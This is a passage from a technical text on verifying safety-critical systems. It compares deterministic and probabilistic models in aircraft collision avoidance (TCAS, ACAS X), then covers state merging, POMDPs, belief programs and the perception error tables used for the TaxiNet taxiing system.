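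The model checker can find mistakes in the program's logic, but not a forklift that the program leaves out. If the agent rewrites its program each time verification fails, it is also choosing among models after seeing the data, and may end up with one that passes because it happens to omit the danger. A confidence sequence stays valid however often the agent checks its estimate of one rate, but it doesn't by itself correct for a search through many programs. One safeguard would be to test the final program on trips that played no part in writing it. Supporting a collision risk of 0.001 per trip through the shortcut would take about 3,000 new trips without a collision, and the forklift traffic would have to stay the same during those trips.

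## Does it matter what is assumed deterministic? The case of aircraft collision avoidance

Any model of two aircraft on a collision course has to hold something fixed, because a computer can't follow every way in which two pilots might fly. Several groups have modelled the same kind of encounter but fixed different parts of it, so comparing their models shows what is lost by making such deterministic assumptions. Some of the models assume that the pilot always responds to a warning after five seconds, while others let the pilot's response vary but assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line.

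The "own aircraft" carries the warning system, and the "intruder" is the aircraft it might hit. A "near collision" means the two come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### TCAS and the obedient pilot

All large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the accidents that led to it. The US Congress made such a system compulsory after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

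TCAS doesn't steer the aircraft. It issues resolution advisories, which tell the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. Once a second, its logic goes through these steps:

1. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines to find when they will be closest and how far apart they will then be.
2. If both the time and the distance are small, it decides to issue an advisory.
3. It predicts the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation.
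4. It picks the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough separation.

Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 20 seconds from meeting, and TCAS tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who responds after exactly 5 seconds gains about 336 feet by the time the aircraft meet. One who takes 10 seconds gains 211 feet, and one who takes 15 seconds gains only 86 feet, which is a near collision. Radar recordings show that pilots' responses vary considerably in delay and strength. The designers of TCAS tried to compensate with many special rules, but its prediction still assumes that every pilot responds in the same way.

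On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the second crew descended as TCAS instructed. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the aircraft would have missed each other if TCAS had detected that the first crew wasn't complying and told the second crew to climb.

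The logic did not allow that reversal. TCAS predicted that both crews would comply, and its advice would have worked if they had. It assigned no probability to disobedience, so it had none to update when the first aircraft kept descending. Only a rule written in advance could change the advice in response to disobedience, and no existing rule covered this case. Engineers later added one. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that this fixed the logic for one situation, and that making it robust in general requires a different design.

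### ACAS X and the random pilot

Their alternative is ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. ACAS X treats an encounter as an MDP. The actions are the possible advisories, and chance determines how the aircraft move. A near collision has a large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one. A computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. If $T_t(s,a)$ is the expected cost of issuing advisory $a$ in state $s$ with $t$ seconds left, then

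$$T_t(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot \min_{a'} T_{t-1}(s',a').$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, and $T_0$ is the cost of a near collision if one has occurred and 0 otherwise. In the 2012 account, the model needed up to 10 million states. The calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. The aircraft carries the table and looks up the lowest-cost advisory every second.

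Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, give the equations of an early version. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the climb rates of the own aircraft and the intruder in feet per minute, and $h$ the height of the own aircraft above the intruder in feet. After one second,

$$v_1' = v_1 + 60\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,3),$$

$$h' = h + \frac{1}{60}\left(\frac{v_0+v_0'}{2} - \frac{v_1+v_1'}{2}\right).$$

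The intruder's vertical acceleration $\varepsilon$ is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. After 20 seconds, the intruder's height typically differs from the straight-line prediction by about 155 feet, and after 40 seconds by about 440 feet. The own aircraft moves in the same random way until its pilot starts to follow the advisory. The aircraft then accelerates at exactly a quarter or a third of g until it reaches the advised speed.

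The response of the own aircraft's pilot is also random. At each one-second update, a pilot who isn't yet complying starts to do so with probability 1/6 for an ordinary climb or descend advisory, and 1/5 for a stronger one. A probability of 1/6 gives an average delay of 5 seconds, the same as the fixed delay in TCAS, but about 16 per cent of pilots still haven't responded after ten updates, and about 3 per cent after twenty.

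Some deterministic assumptions remain. In this version, the aircraft are certain to meet horizontally after 40 seconds, and a pilot who has begun to comply continues as long as the advisory stays the same. To keep the table finite, the designers also replaced the normal distribution with a few sample values. In any second, at most one of the two aircraft accelerates at random, by about 5.2 feet per second squared (about 0.16 g) up or down, so the modeled intruder never accelerates harder than that.

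A small change to the pilot model can greatly alter the advice. Kochenderfer and colleagues computed a simplified table for a pilot who always takes exactly 5 seconds to respond. With less than 5 seconds left before a potential collision, the best action in that model is to issue no advisory, because none can take effect in time and each one carries a penalty. If the model allows for immediate responses, a late advisory becomes worth issuing. A real pilot might respond in two seconds, so a system that assumes the fixed delay would issue no advisory when one could still help.

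The random motion of the aircraft also changes the timing of advisories. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the table sometimes delays an advisory until it is clearer which one is drifting higher, to avoid committing the pilot to the wrong direction. TCAS does not delay advisories in this way.

### What happens when the pilot model is wrong

An earlier version of this method assumed a deterministic pilot. In 2011, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, replaced this assumption with two probabilistic pilot models. In both, the pilot responds to a first advisory with probability 1/6 in each second. When the advisory changes, the pilot responds to the new one with probability 1/4. Otherwise, the pilot ignores all advisories in one model and keeps following the old advisory in the other, as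 a pilot might continue to descend after hearing "climb".

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer computed a table for each of the three pilots. They then tested every table, and TCAS, with every pilot in half a million simulated encounters. The results below are near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Logic | Tested with the deterministic pilot | Tested with the pilot who may ignore changes | Tested with the pilot who may follow old advice |
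|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the deterministic pilot | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Optimised for the pilot who may ignore changes | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Optimised for the pilot who may follow old advice | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The table optimised for the deterministic pilot does well with that pilot, but has 142 per cent more near collisions with the pilot who may ignore changes. The table optimised for the pilot who may ignore changes does about as well with the deterministic pilot as the first table does. The difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is well within the experiment's error, since the standard errors average about 10 per cent of the estimates.

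The tables for random pilots were more robust but alerted slightly more often, issuing advisories in about 13 per cent of encounters, compared with 11.5 per cent for the deterministic pilot's table. TCAS issued them in 47.5 per cent. The encounters came from a statistical model based on nine months of radar data, but the pilots' responses came from the three assumed models. The experiment therefore shows that a table for a random pilot is less sensitive to error, but it does not show that either random pilot model is realistic.

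The costs also limit how far the table reduces the risk of collision. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer set the cost of a near collision to 1 and the cost of a first advisory to 0.01. Leaving aside later costs, the system therefore issues an advisory only if it reduces the probability of a near collision by more than 0.01. A reversal also has a cost of 0.01, but no rule forbids it, so the system can reverse an advisory whenever the expected benefit is large enough. TCAS lacked this flexibility at Überlingen.

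The system has to infer whether its own pilot is complying. Each second, it compares the aircraft's climb rate with what a compliant or unresponsive pilot would produce and updates the probability that the pilot is complying. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for "descend", 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for "climb", so the system issued "descend". It strengthened the advisory two seconds later, and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. TCAS also advised a descent, but six seconds later, and a near collision followed.

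The more developed 2012 version of ACAS X again did better than TCAS in simulation. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. This ratio was 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, and ACAS X issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. On approaches to parallel runways, however, it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the model, which did not explicitly include such approaches.

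### A probability under perfect compliance

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou built a table from the published design and examined it with a model checker as well as simulation. Holding the table fixed turns the MDP into a Markov chain. They wrote their own software because existing tools couldn't express the interpolation between table entries or handle the largest models.

From the most dangerous starting state, the probability of a near collision was $6.92 \times 10^{-4}$. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou then computed the probability given that the pilot always complies immediately, and the highest value was $2.30 \times 10^{-8}$, about 30,000 times lower.

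It is tempting to read the second figure as the risk with a deterministic pilot who always responds immediately, but it is a conditional probability:

$$\Pr(F\ near\ collision \mid G\ comply) = \frac{\Pr(F\ near\ collision \text{ and } G\ comply)}{\Pr(G\ comply)}.$$

In the model, the probability that a pilot complies immediately with a new advisory is only 1/6 or 1/5, so each new advisory makes a run with perfect compliance five or six times less likely. Runs without advisories are unaffected. Conditioning on perfect compliance therefore gives extra weight to encounters that need few advisories, which are often the easy ones.

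Suppose half of all encounters need no advisory and are safe. The other half need an ordinary advisory and then a stronger one, and have a near-collision risk of 0.001 even if the pilot complies immediately with both. With a deterministic pilot who always complies immediately, the overall risk is 0.0005. With the random pilot, only one in 30 of the difficult encounters meets the condition of immediate compliance, so the conditional risk is about 0.00003, roughly fifteen times lower. Conditioning can also overstate the risk, because near collisions without any advisory keep their full weight.

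The published figure still gives a limit for the deterministic pilot. A run in which the pilot complies at once with two new advisories is at most 36 times as likely with the deterministic pilot as with the random one. If the pilot always complies at once, near collisions after at most two advisories therefore have a total probability of at most $36 \times 2.30 \times 10^{-8}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-7}$. This is less than 1/800 of the original risk. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou conclude that most near collisions happen because the pilot reacts late or not at all. For these runs, their conclusion still holds after the correction, but the factor of 30,000 does not. Each further advisory can raise the limit sixfold.

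A near collision can also happen even when the pilot complies immediately. In a typical case, the pilot's aircraft is climbing towards the intruder's altitude and would pass safely above the intruder. The intruder then starts to climb faster, so ACAS X tells the pilot to descend. At that moment the intruder slows its climb, and the two aircraft stay too close together. Random accelerations rarely produce this sequence, so it adds little to the computed risk. If a worst-case scheduler controlled the intruder, it could choose the sequence every time.

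### How the grid changes the risk

The model checker works with a grid of heights and climb rates. In the original grid, the heights are 100 feet apart, which is also the vertical limit for a near collision. When an aircraft's predicted height lies between two grid points, the model divides the probability between them. For example, if two aircraft pass 150 feet apart, half the probability goes to 100 feet and counts as a near collision, even though 150 feet is outside the limit.

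Von Essen and Giannakopoulou tested the same table on finer grids and averaged over a range of starting positions. With grid heights 50 feet apart, the probability of a near collision was $4.85 \times 10^{-4}$. With heights 10 feet apart and a finer grid for climb rates, it fell to $2.90 \times 10^{-4}$. They also ran nearly 39 million simulations without a grid, which put it between $2.48 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2.58 \times 10^{-4}$ with 95 per cent probability. The coarser grids overstated the risk here, but there is no proof that interpolation always does so, as there is for the boxes in MOSAIC.

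Refining the grid before computing the table had the opposite effect. With the same costs, the new tables allowed more near collisions but issued so many fewer alerts that the total expected cost fell. Designers who refine the grid therefore have to choose the costs again. After searching for better costs, von Essen and Giannakopoulou found tables whose near-collision probability was about 15 to 17 per cent lower than the original's on the same grid.

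One of these tables produced slightly fewer alerts than the original on a medium grid and slightly more on a fine one. A comparison of two designs can therefore depend on the grid, even though real aircraft fly in continuous space. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou recommend making the final comparison in simulation.

### Proofs with a straight-flying intruder

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, models continuous flight paths instead of using a grid. The model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions, such as issuing an advisory, with motion that follows differential equations. It uses no probabilities. The theorems cover every flight path that the assumptions allow, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the proofs.

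They assume that the intruder's vertical speed and the two aircraft's relative horizontal velocity are constant. The own aircraft's pilot has more freedom and may climb faster than the advisory requires, but must start to comply within a set delay and accelerate at no less than a set rate. This is almost the reverse of von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, in which the intruder's vertical motion is random and the own aircraft accelerates at an exact rate once its pilot complies.

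For a climb advisory, the important path is the lowest one that still counts as compliance. Let $v$ be the own aircraft's climb rate relative to the intruder, $u$ the required relative rate and $a$ the minimum acceleration. If the pilot responds immediately and $v$ is below $u$, the minimum height gained after $t$ seconds is

$$h_{min}(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \frac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{if } t < (u-v)/a\\[4pt] ut - \frac{(u-v)^2}{2a} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

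The advisory is safe if, at every moment, the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or the intruder is more than 100 feet below this minimum path. Any other permitted response takes the own aircraft higher, so the theorem covers them all with a condition on this path alone.

For example, suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and approach each other at 800 feet per second. If the pilot immediately follows an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute with an acceleration of 0.25 g, gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,950 feet apart. If the pilot first flies level for 5 seconds, the aircraft need to start more than about 8,950 feet apart.

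Requiring one advisory to be safe forever is too strict, because ACAS X can correct its advice later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also defined "safeable" advisories, which are safe for a few seconds and leave time for a second advisory that keeps the aircraft apart.

They compared both definitions with version 13 of the ACAS X tables, which contained over 648 billion combinations of states. The check took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. They counted a conflict wherever the table's advisory failed the theorem's test but another advisory would have passed. For the stricter definition, they checked about 196 billion states in which no advisory was active and found about 15 billion conflicts. For safeable advisories, they found between 32 million and 899 million conflicts in the full table, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. These counts don't give the probability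 of bad advice in flight, because aircraft may rarely or never enter many of those states.

In one conflict, the intruder is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 600 feet above the own aircraft. The horizontal gap is closing at 200 feet per second, with the own aircraft climbing at 1,980 feet per minute and the intruder descending at 1,500. On their present courses, they will reach the same height while still far apart horizontally, and the own aircraft will pass 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off with an acceleration of 0.25 g, the aircraft will pass only about 30 feet apart vertically unless a later advisory corrects the mistake. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was changing the design.

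Advice that conflicts with the theorem is not always bad. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so some advisories that don't meet them are still safe. The assumption of straight flight can also be wrong, since an aircraft that is climbing or descending fast may be more likely to level off than to continue. ACAS X may also wait deliberately to avoid an unnecessary alert.

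The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and covered only the tables' grid points, not the interpolated values between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the tables, not a verification.

They criticise von Essen and Giannakopoulou for analysing a model so close to the one behind ACAS X that any mistake in the design model can recur in the analysis. They are right that a check needs some independence from the design. Their own theorems can be reused for a new table, whereas the model checking has to be repeated. But they gain this independence partly by leaving out the intruder's manoeuvres, which caused the near collisions that von Essen and Giannakopoulou found under perfect compliance.

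### Letting the intruder manoeuvre

If the intruder climbs whenever the own aircraft does, the gap between them may never open, and a theorem about straight flight doesn't rule that out. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) therefore treats the encounter as a hybrid game, in which the two pilots make separate decisions and the aircraft move continuously. It doesn't assume that the intruder wants to collide, since the intruder may be confused, or its pilot may interfere while trying to avoid a collision.

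In each round, the system issues an advisory that meets the safety condition, and the own pilot chooses an acceleration within the aircraft's limits. The intruder then chooses its acceleration. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, the own pilot's choice may depend on the advisory but not on what the intruder is about to do. The aircraft then fly for some time, and the round can repeat. The proof requires a winning strategy for the own pilot, one that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder chooses.

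No such strategy can exist if the intruder is strictly more manoeuvrable. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore limit the intruder's acceleration and assume that the own aircraft can overcome its worst permitted manoeuvre. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the own aircraft can accelerate upwards at 0.25 g. Ignoring limits on climb rate, gaining 100 feet takes about 5.0 seconds if the intruder stays level. If the intruder can follow at up to 0.1 g, it can take about 6.4 seconds. If the intruder can follow at 0.25 g, the own aircraft can't be sure of ever gaining the 100 feet by climbing.

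Several of the models let the intruder vary its vertical speed, and another lets it change the horizontal closing speed. KeYmaera X checked the proofs for single advisories and for an advisory followed by a correction. For the crew at Überlingen that followed its advisory, the other aircraft was a manoeuvring intruder of this kind. The theorem covers such an encounter if the intruder stays within its acceleration limit and the encounter begins in the theorem's safe region.

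The result is weaker than Jeannin and colleagues' theorem in one respect, because it shows only that the own aircraft's pilot has some manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, not that every way of following the advisory avoids one. It also doesn't show that the ACAS X tables always choose a suitable advisory. A pilot who responds late, or doesn't find the right acceleration, can still have a near collision.

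The theorem is also hard to combine with the random intruder of ACAS X. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so it will sometimes produce accelerations above the limit set in the game. If that limit were 0.25 g, the intruder would exceed it at least once in about a quarter of 40-second encounters. Most of these brief accelerations would be harmless, but the theorem no longer applies after any of them. A useful combined bound would have to account for how much a short violation affects safety.

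### The assumptions side by side

| Model | Own pilot | Intruder's vertical motion | Sensors | Horizontal motion | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Responds after 5 seconds at 0.25 g | Straight line | Rules compensate for errors | Straight line | Advice without a formal guarantee |
| Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer | Random response | Random acceleration | Exact, but compliance is inferred | Random acceleration | Advice with approximately the lowest expected cost |
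| Von Essen and Giannakopoulou | Random response | Random acceleration | Exact | Certain to meet after 40 seconds | Probability of a near collision |
| Jeannin and colleagues | Any response within limits | Constant speed | Exact | Constant relative velocity | No near collision from the states identified as safe |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Chooses a winning manoeuvre | Any acceleration within a limit | Exact | Constant, or limited changes in one model | A manoeuvre that avoids a near collision exists |

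The pilot model has the clearest measured effect. In the 2011 experiment, a wrong deterministic model of the pilot more than doubled the number of near collisions. No comparable experiment isolates the effect of the intruder model, but that model matters greatly for the proofs, because a theorem that assumes straight flight no longer applies once the intruder turns or changes its vertical speed.

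None of the proofs includes sensor errors. ACAS X allows for them during flight by calculating how likely each state is and weighting the table's costs accordingly. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) explains that the offline calculation nevertheless treats the state as known.

Aviation rules don't require a system to prevent every near collision. Katz and colleagues cite international limits that cap the risk ratio of systems equivalent to TCAS at 0.18 if the intruder has no such system and 0.04 if it does. A theorem without probabilities can't show that a system meets these limits. A simulation can estimate the ratio, but it may miss a rare state in which the table gives bad advice. Using both is therefore reasonable, as long as nobody assumes that they model the intruder in the same way.

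### ACAS X in 2026

ACAS X is now a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for large aircraft, ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft and ACAS Xr for helicopters and other rotorcraft. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that ACAS Xa is approved for use in European airspace, but that operators have not yet deployed it.

Interest in aircraft collision avoidance grew after a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. The jet's TCAS, which suppresses resolution advisories below a set altitude, worked as designed but issued none because the aircraft were too low, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The helicopter had no integrated system to warn of traffic. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators said that ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr could have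 significantly reduced the risk.

This fixed altitude limit can matter more than a careful model of the pilot, because an advisory that the rules suppress has no effect, however good the table is. The NTSB's January 2026 presentation, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), found that ACAS Xa gave better alerts than TCAS and that its altitude limits could be lower. The board recommended that the FAA study lower limits and require ACAS Xa on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

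Congress has considered two bills on the subject. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which failed in the House, and the House passed the ALERT Act. According to a March summary by the House Transportation Committee (2026), the ALERT Act would require aircraft in several categories that must now carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the two chambers had not agreed on a common text as of late July.

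Without a new law or rule, the change to ACAS Xa will be slow, because current requirements would mandate it only on newly certified aircraft types. A product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, told AIN that he therefore expects it to be introduced between 2035 and 2040. The first aircraft to use ACAS Xa will mostly meet intruders that still carry TCAS. It coordinates with them using the same messages as TCAS, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. But an intruder whose pilot is responding to TCAS is unlikely to fly straight or accelerate at random, so analyses of these mixed encounters need a model of the other pilot as well.

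## Does the state contain what matters? Memory, sensors and perception

Whether a pilot has just received a collision-avoidance (TCAS) advisory affects what the pilot does next, but the aircraft's position and speed don't reveal it. A model whose states record only positions and speeds therefore has the same state with or without an advisory. The next state then depends on past states as well as the current one, so the process is not Markov, and a bound that assumes it is may not hold.

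The delivery robot shows how such a bound fails. Suppose it looks at most three times, then goes even if its view is still blocked. In the model, each look independently gives a clear view with probability 0.8, so the robot goes without one with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, and its collision risk is about 0.0103. Now suppose that a parked van blocks the view throughout one approach in five, and that the first look succeeds in the other four. The first look still succeeds 80 per cent of the time, as in the model, but after one failure every further look fails too. The robot therefore goes without a clear view with probability 0.2, and its collision risk is 0.018.

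The state *blocked* doesn't record whether the robot has already looked and failed. A modeller can find this kind of mistake by comparing how often each outcome follows a first look with how often it follows a look made after a failed one. If the frequencies differ, the modeller should split the state.

The software can't decide for the modeller what the state must contain. In Stormvogel, a Python library for building models, the user defines when two states count as the same, and the program explores each state only once. Volk and colleagues point out that this comparison must include all relevant information. Their model of the orchard game leaves out the basket because the fruit still on the trees determines who can win. Leaving out the raven's position would have made a nearly lost game look the same as a new one.

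### When merging states is safe

Probabilistic bisimulation, which K. G. Larsen and A. Skou described in 1991, is an exact condition for merging states. It starts by sorting the states into classes. Any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class must have the same labels, and for every action $a$ and every class $C$ they must satisfy

$$\sum_{s'\in C}\delta(s,a)(s') = \sum_{s'\in C}\delta(t,a)(s').$$

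The two states must lead to the same classes with the same probabilities, but not necessarily to the same states. For Markov chains, this condition is usually called lumpability. In a probabilistic automaton, each distribution that an action allows in $s$ must have a match in $t$, and vice versa.

Suppose the robot waits on ground that is either *dry* or *wet*, and both states have the label "waiting". Each of the states *across* and *crash* leads only to itself.

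| From | to *dry* | to *wet* | to *across* | to *crash* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dry* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| *wet*, good tyres | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| *wet*, worn tyres | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

With good tyres, the robot keeps waiting with probability 0.5 from both *dry* and *wet*, and the other transition probabilities match too. The modeller can therefore merge the two into one state, *waiting*, whose crash risk $x$ satisfies $x = 0.01 + 0.5x$, so $x = 0.02$. The four-state chain gives the same crash risk, and the two chains also agree on every other PCTL requirement.

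With worn tyres the condition fails. The true risk is 0.04 from *dry* and about 0.073 from *wet*, and no single number for *waiting* can reproduce both. Averaging the two rows gives 0.06, which is too low for a robot that starts in the wet. The modeller can still merge the states safely by using an interval for the chance of a crash at each step. With an interval from 0.01 to 0.05, the worst-case risk is 0.1, which is a valid but loose bound for both starting states.

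Real data rarely satisfy the condition exactly. If the class probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the merged model is off by at most $n\varepsilon$ after $n$ steps, by the earlier argument about accumulating errors. The same question arises for ProbGuard, which groups an agent's situations by a short list of true-or-false conditions.

### Acting on a belief

Splitting *blocked* into "blocked by a cart" and "blocked by a van" corrects the first example's model, but the robot may not be able to tell which state it is in. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, represents this uncertainty. It extends an MDP with a finite set of observations and a function $O$, where $O(s',o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ on arrival in $s'$. The policy may use past actions and observations but not the state itself. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention using POMDPs for autonomous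 systems with unreliable sensors and for security protocols with secret keys.

What the agent can work out is a belief $b$, a probability for each state given everything observed so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',o)\sum_{s}\delta(s,a)(s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(s'',o)\sum_{s}\delta(s,a)(s'')\,b(s)}.$$

The inner sum gives the predicted probability of each new state. The factor $O$ weights each probability by how well that state fits the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

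Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.8 that the way is clear. Its sensor says "clear" 95 per cent of the time when the way is clear and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. The way doesn't change while the robot takes a reading. If the reading is "clear", the belief becomes

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.95}{0.8\times 0.95 + 0.2\times 0.10} = \frac{0.76}{0.78}\approx 0.97.$$

A reading of "blocked" would lower the belief to about 0.18. At a busier crossing, where the way is clear only 20 per cent of the time, the same "clear" reading raises it only to 0.70. To judge how safe it is to trust a reading, an operator therefore needs to know how often the way is clear as well as the sensor's error rates.

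The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the observation, so a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs, though there are infinitely many possible beliefs. ACAS X uses such a belief in flight to weight the costs in its table.

### What no algorithm can decide

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every finite POMDP with rational probabilities, whether some policy reaches a goal state with probability greater than a given threshold $\lambda$ when there is no limit on the number of steps. The set of goal states and the threshold, which lies between 0 and 1, are part of the input.

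This holds even if the agent has no sensor and, like the scheduler that observes nothing, has to fix its actions in advance. One of Rabin's automata becomes such a POMDP if we add an action "stop" that leads from the automaton's final states to the goal and from all other states to a dead end. Some policy then reaches the goal with probability greater than $\lambda$ exactly when the automaton accepts some tape, so this problem is undecidable for the same reason as the scheduler's.

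A computer can try all plans of one step, then of two steps, and so on. If some plan beats the threshold, it will eventually find one. When the "goal" is a crash and a worst-case scheduler chooses the plan, this search can show that a system is unsafe, but it may never end if the system is safe.

The problem becomes decidable if the number of steps is limited, because there are only finitely many policies that don't randomise, and randomising can't improve on the best of them. Even with only two actions and two observations, a five-step policy specifies an action for each of 31 histories, so there are $2^{31}$ policies, or about two billion. Practical methods discard a partial policy if, at every belief, some other partial policy does at least as well.

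A designer can also limit the agent's memory. The rule "go after two 'clear' readings in a row" needs to remember only whether the last reading was "clear". Combining it with the POMDP produces a Markov chain with at most twice as many states, and a model checker can compute the rule's risk even over an unlimited horizon. That risk can be high. For example, if a van stays parked on the crossing and the sensor's errors are independent, the robot will eventually get two false "clear" readings in a row with probability 1.

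Limiting memory helps less with verification. A worst-case scheduler may have more memory than the analyst allowed for, so searching only schedulers with limited memory doesn't give an upper bound on harm. The bound for a scheduler with full information still holds, though it may be much too high.

### Programs that test their own beliefs

Belief programs, which Belle and Levesque proposed in 2015, carry out the belief update themselves. Their actions and sensors may be noisy, and the conditions in statements such as "if" and "while" refer to what the program believes. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) gives the example of a robot that looks for coffee along a line. The coffee is at position 2. The robot starts at 0 but believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. Each attempt to move one unit east works half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where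 it is. The robot uses its sensor while it is too unsure of its position, moves east otherwise, and stops once it is certain that it has reached the coffee.

The sensor detects coffee with probability 0.8 when the robot is at the coffee's position, but also with probability 0.1 from one unit away. The robot wrongly assumes the sensor is perfect. After one attempted move, it believes it is at 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. One positive reading then makes it certain that it is at 2. With the sensor's true error rates, the same update would give a probability of only 0.8 for position 2. The robot can't actually have got beyond position 1, so it stops one unit short of the coffee. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, after a single move and reading.

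A model of a program that has beliefs about the world needs one set of probabilities for the world and another for those beliefs. Liu and Lakemeyer's framework has both. Its requirements are written in a variant of PCTL and concern the robot's beliefs. For example, one requirement is that the robot will almost certainly become sure, eventually, that it has reached the coffee. Proving this wouldn't show that the robot is anywhere near the coffee, so a safety case would need a separate requirement about its actual position.

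Liu and Lakemeyer use the result about probabilistic automata to prove that verifying belief programs is also undecidable in general, even for programs whose actions have the same effect in every state. The problem remains undecidable without the sensor if the effects of actions may depend on the state. They leave open the case in which neither the effects nor their probabilities depend on the state.

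### A neural network as a table of error rates

The function $O$ is easy to write down for a sensor with two readings, but a camera can produce millions of images, and nobody has a formula for how likely each one is in a given state. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by replacing the camera and the neural network that processes its images with a table of error rates.

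Their case is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a picture of the taxiway, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distances into five ranges and the headings into three, and compared the network's answers with the truth on 11,108 images. For headings, the result was:

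| True heading | Network reads "straight" | Network reads "left" | Network reads "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left (2,101 images) | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right (1,972 images) | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

Each step of the Markov chain draws an estimated position and heading from the tables, lets the controller choose a turn, and moves the aircraft. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the centre line, or if it turns more than 35 degrees away from that line.

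The published probabilities let us trace one route to failure by hand. An aircraft starts on the centre line with a straight heading. The controller steers right with probability 0.27, mostly because the network misreads the heading as "left". The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. The controller then steers right again with probability 0.037, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree heading limit. The chance of breaking the limit within two steps is therefore about 0.01. Neither mistake would have mattered much alone, so we can learn little about safety from an error rate per image without a model of the whole loop.

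The zero in the table is also an estimate. The network never read "right" in 2,101 images of a left heading, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.0014, at 95 per cent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the whole system, but they ignored transitions that never occurred in their data, and they could not complete the calculation for more than four steps within two hours.

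### Errors that persist

The chain draws an independent error at every step. Suppose a camera misses an obstacle in one frame out of ten, and a vehicle brakes if any of five frames shows the obstacle. If the misses are independent, the camera misses it in all five frames with probability $0.1^5$, or $10^{-5}$. If every miss comes from low sun that blinds the camera for all five frames, the probability is 0.1, ten thousand times higher. In an intermediate case, where each miss is followed by another with probability 0.5, it is $0.1 \times 0.5^4$, or about 0.006. The error rate per frame is 0.1 in all three cases, so an analyst can't distinguish them from a table like TaxiNet's and needs sequences of frames.

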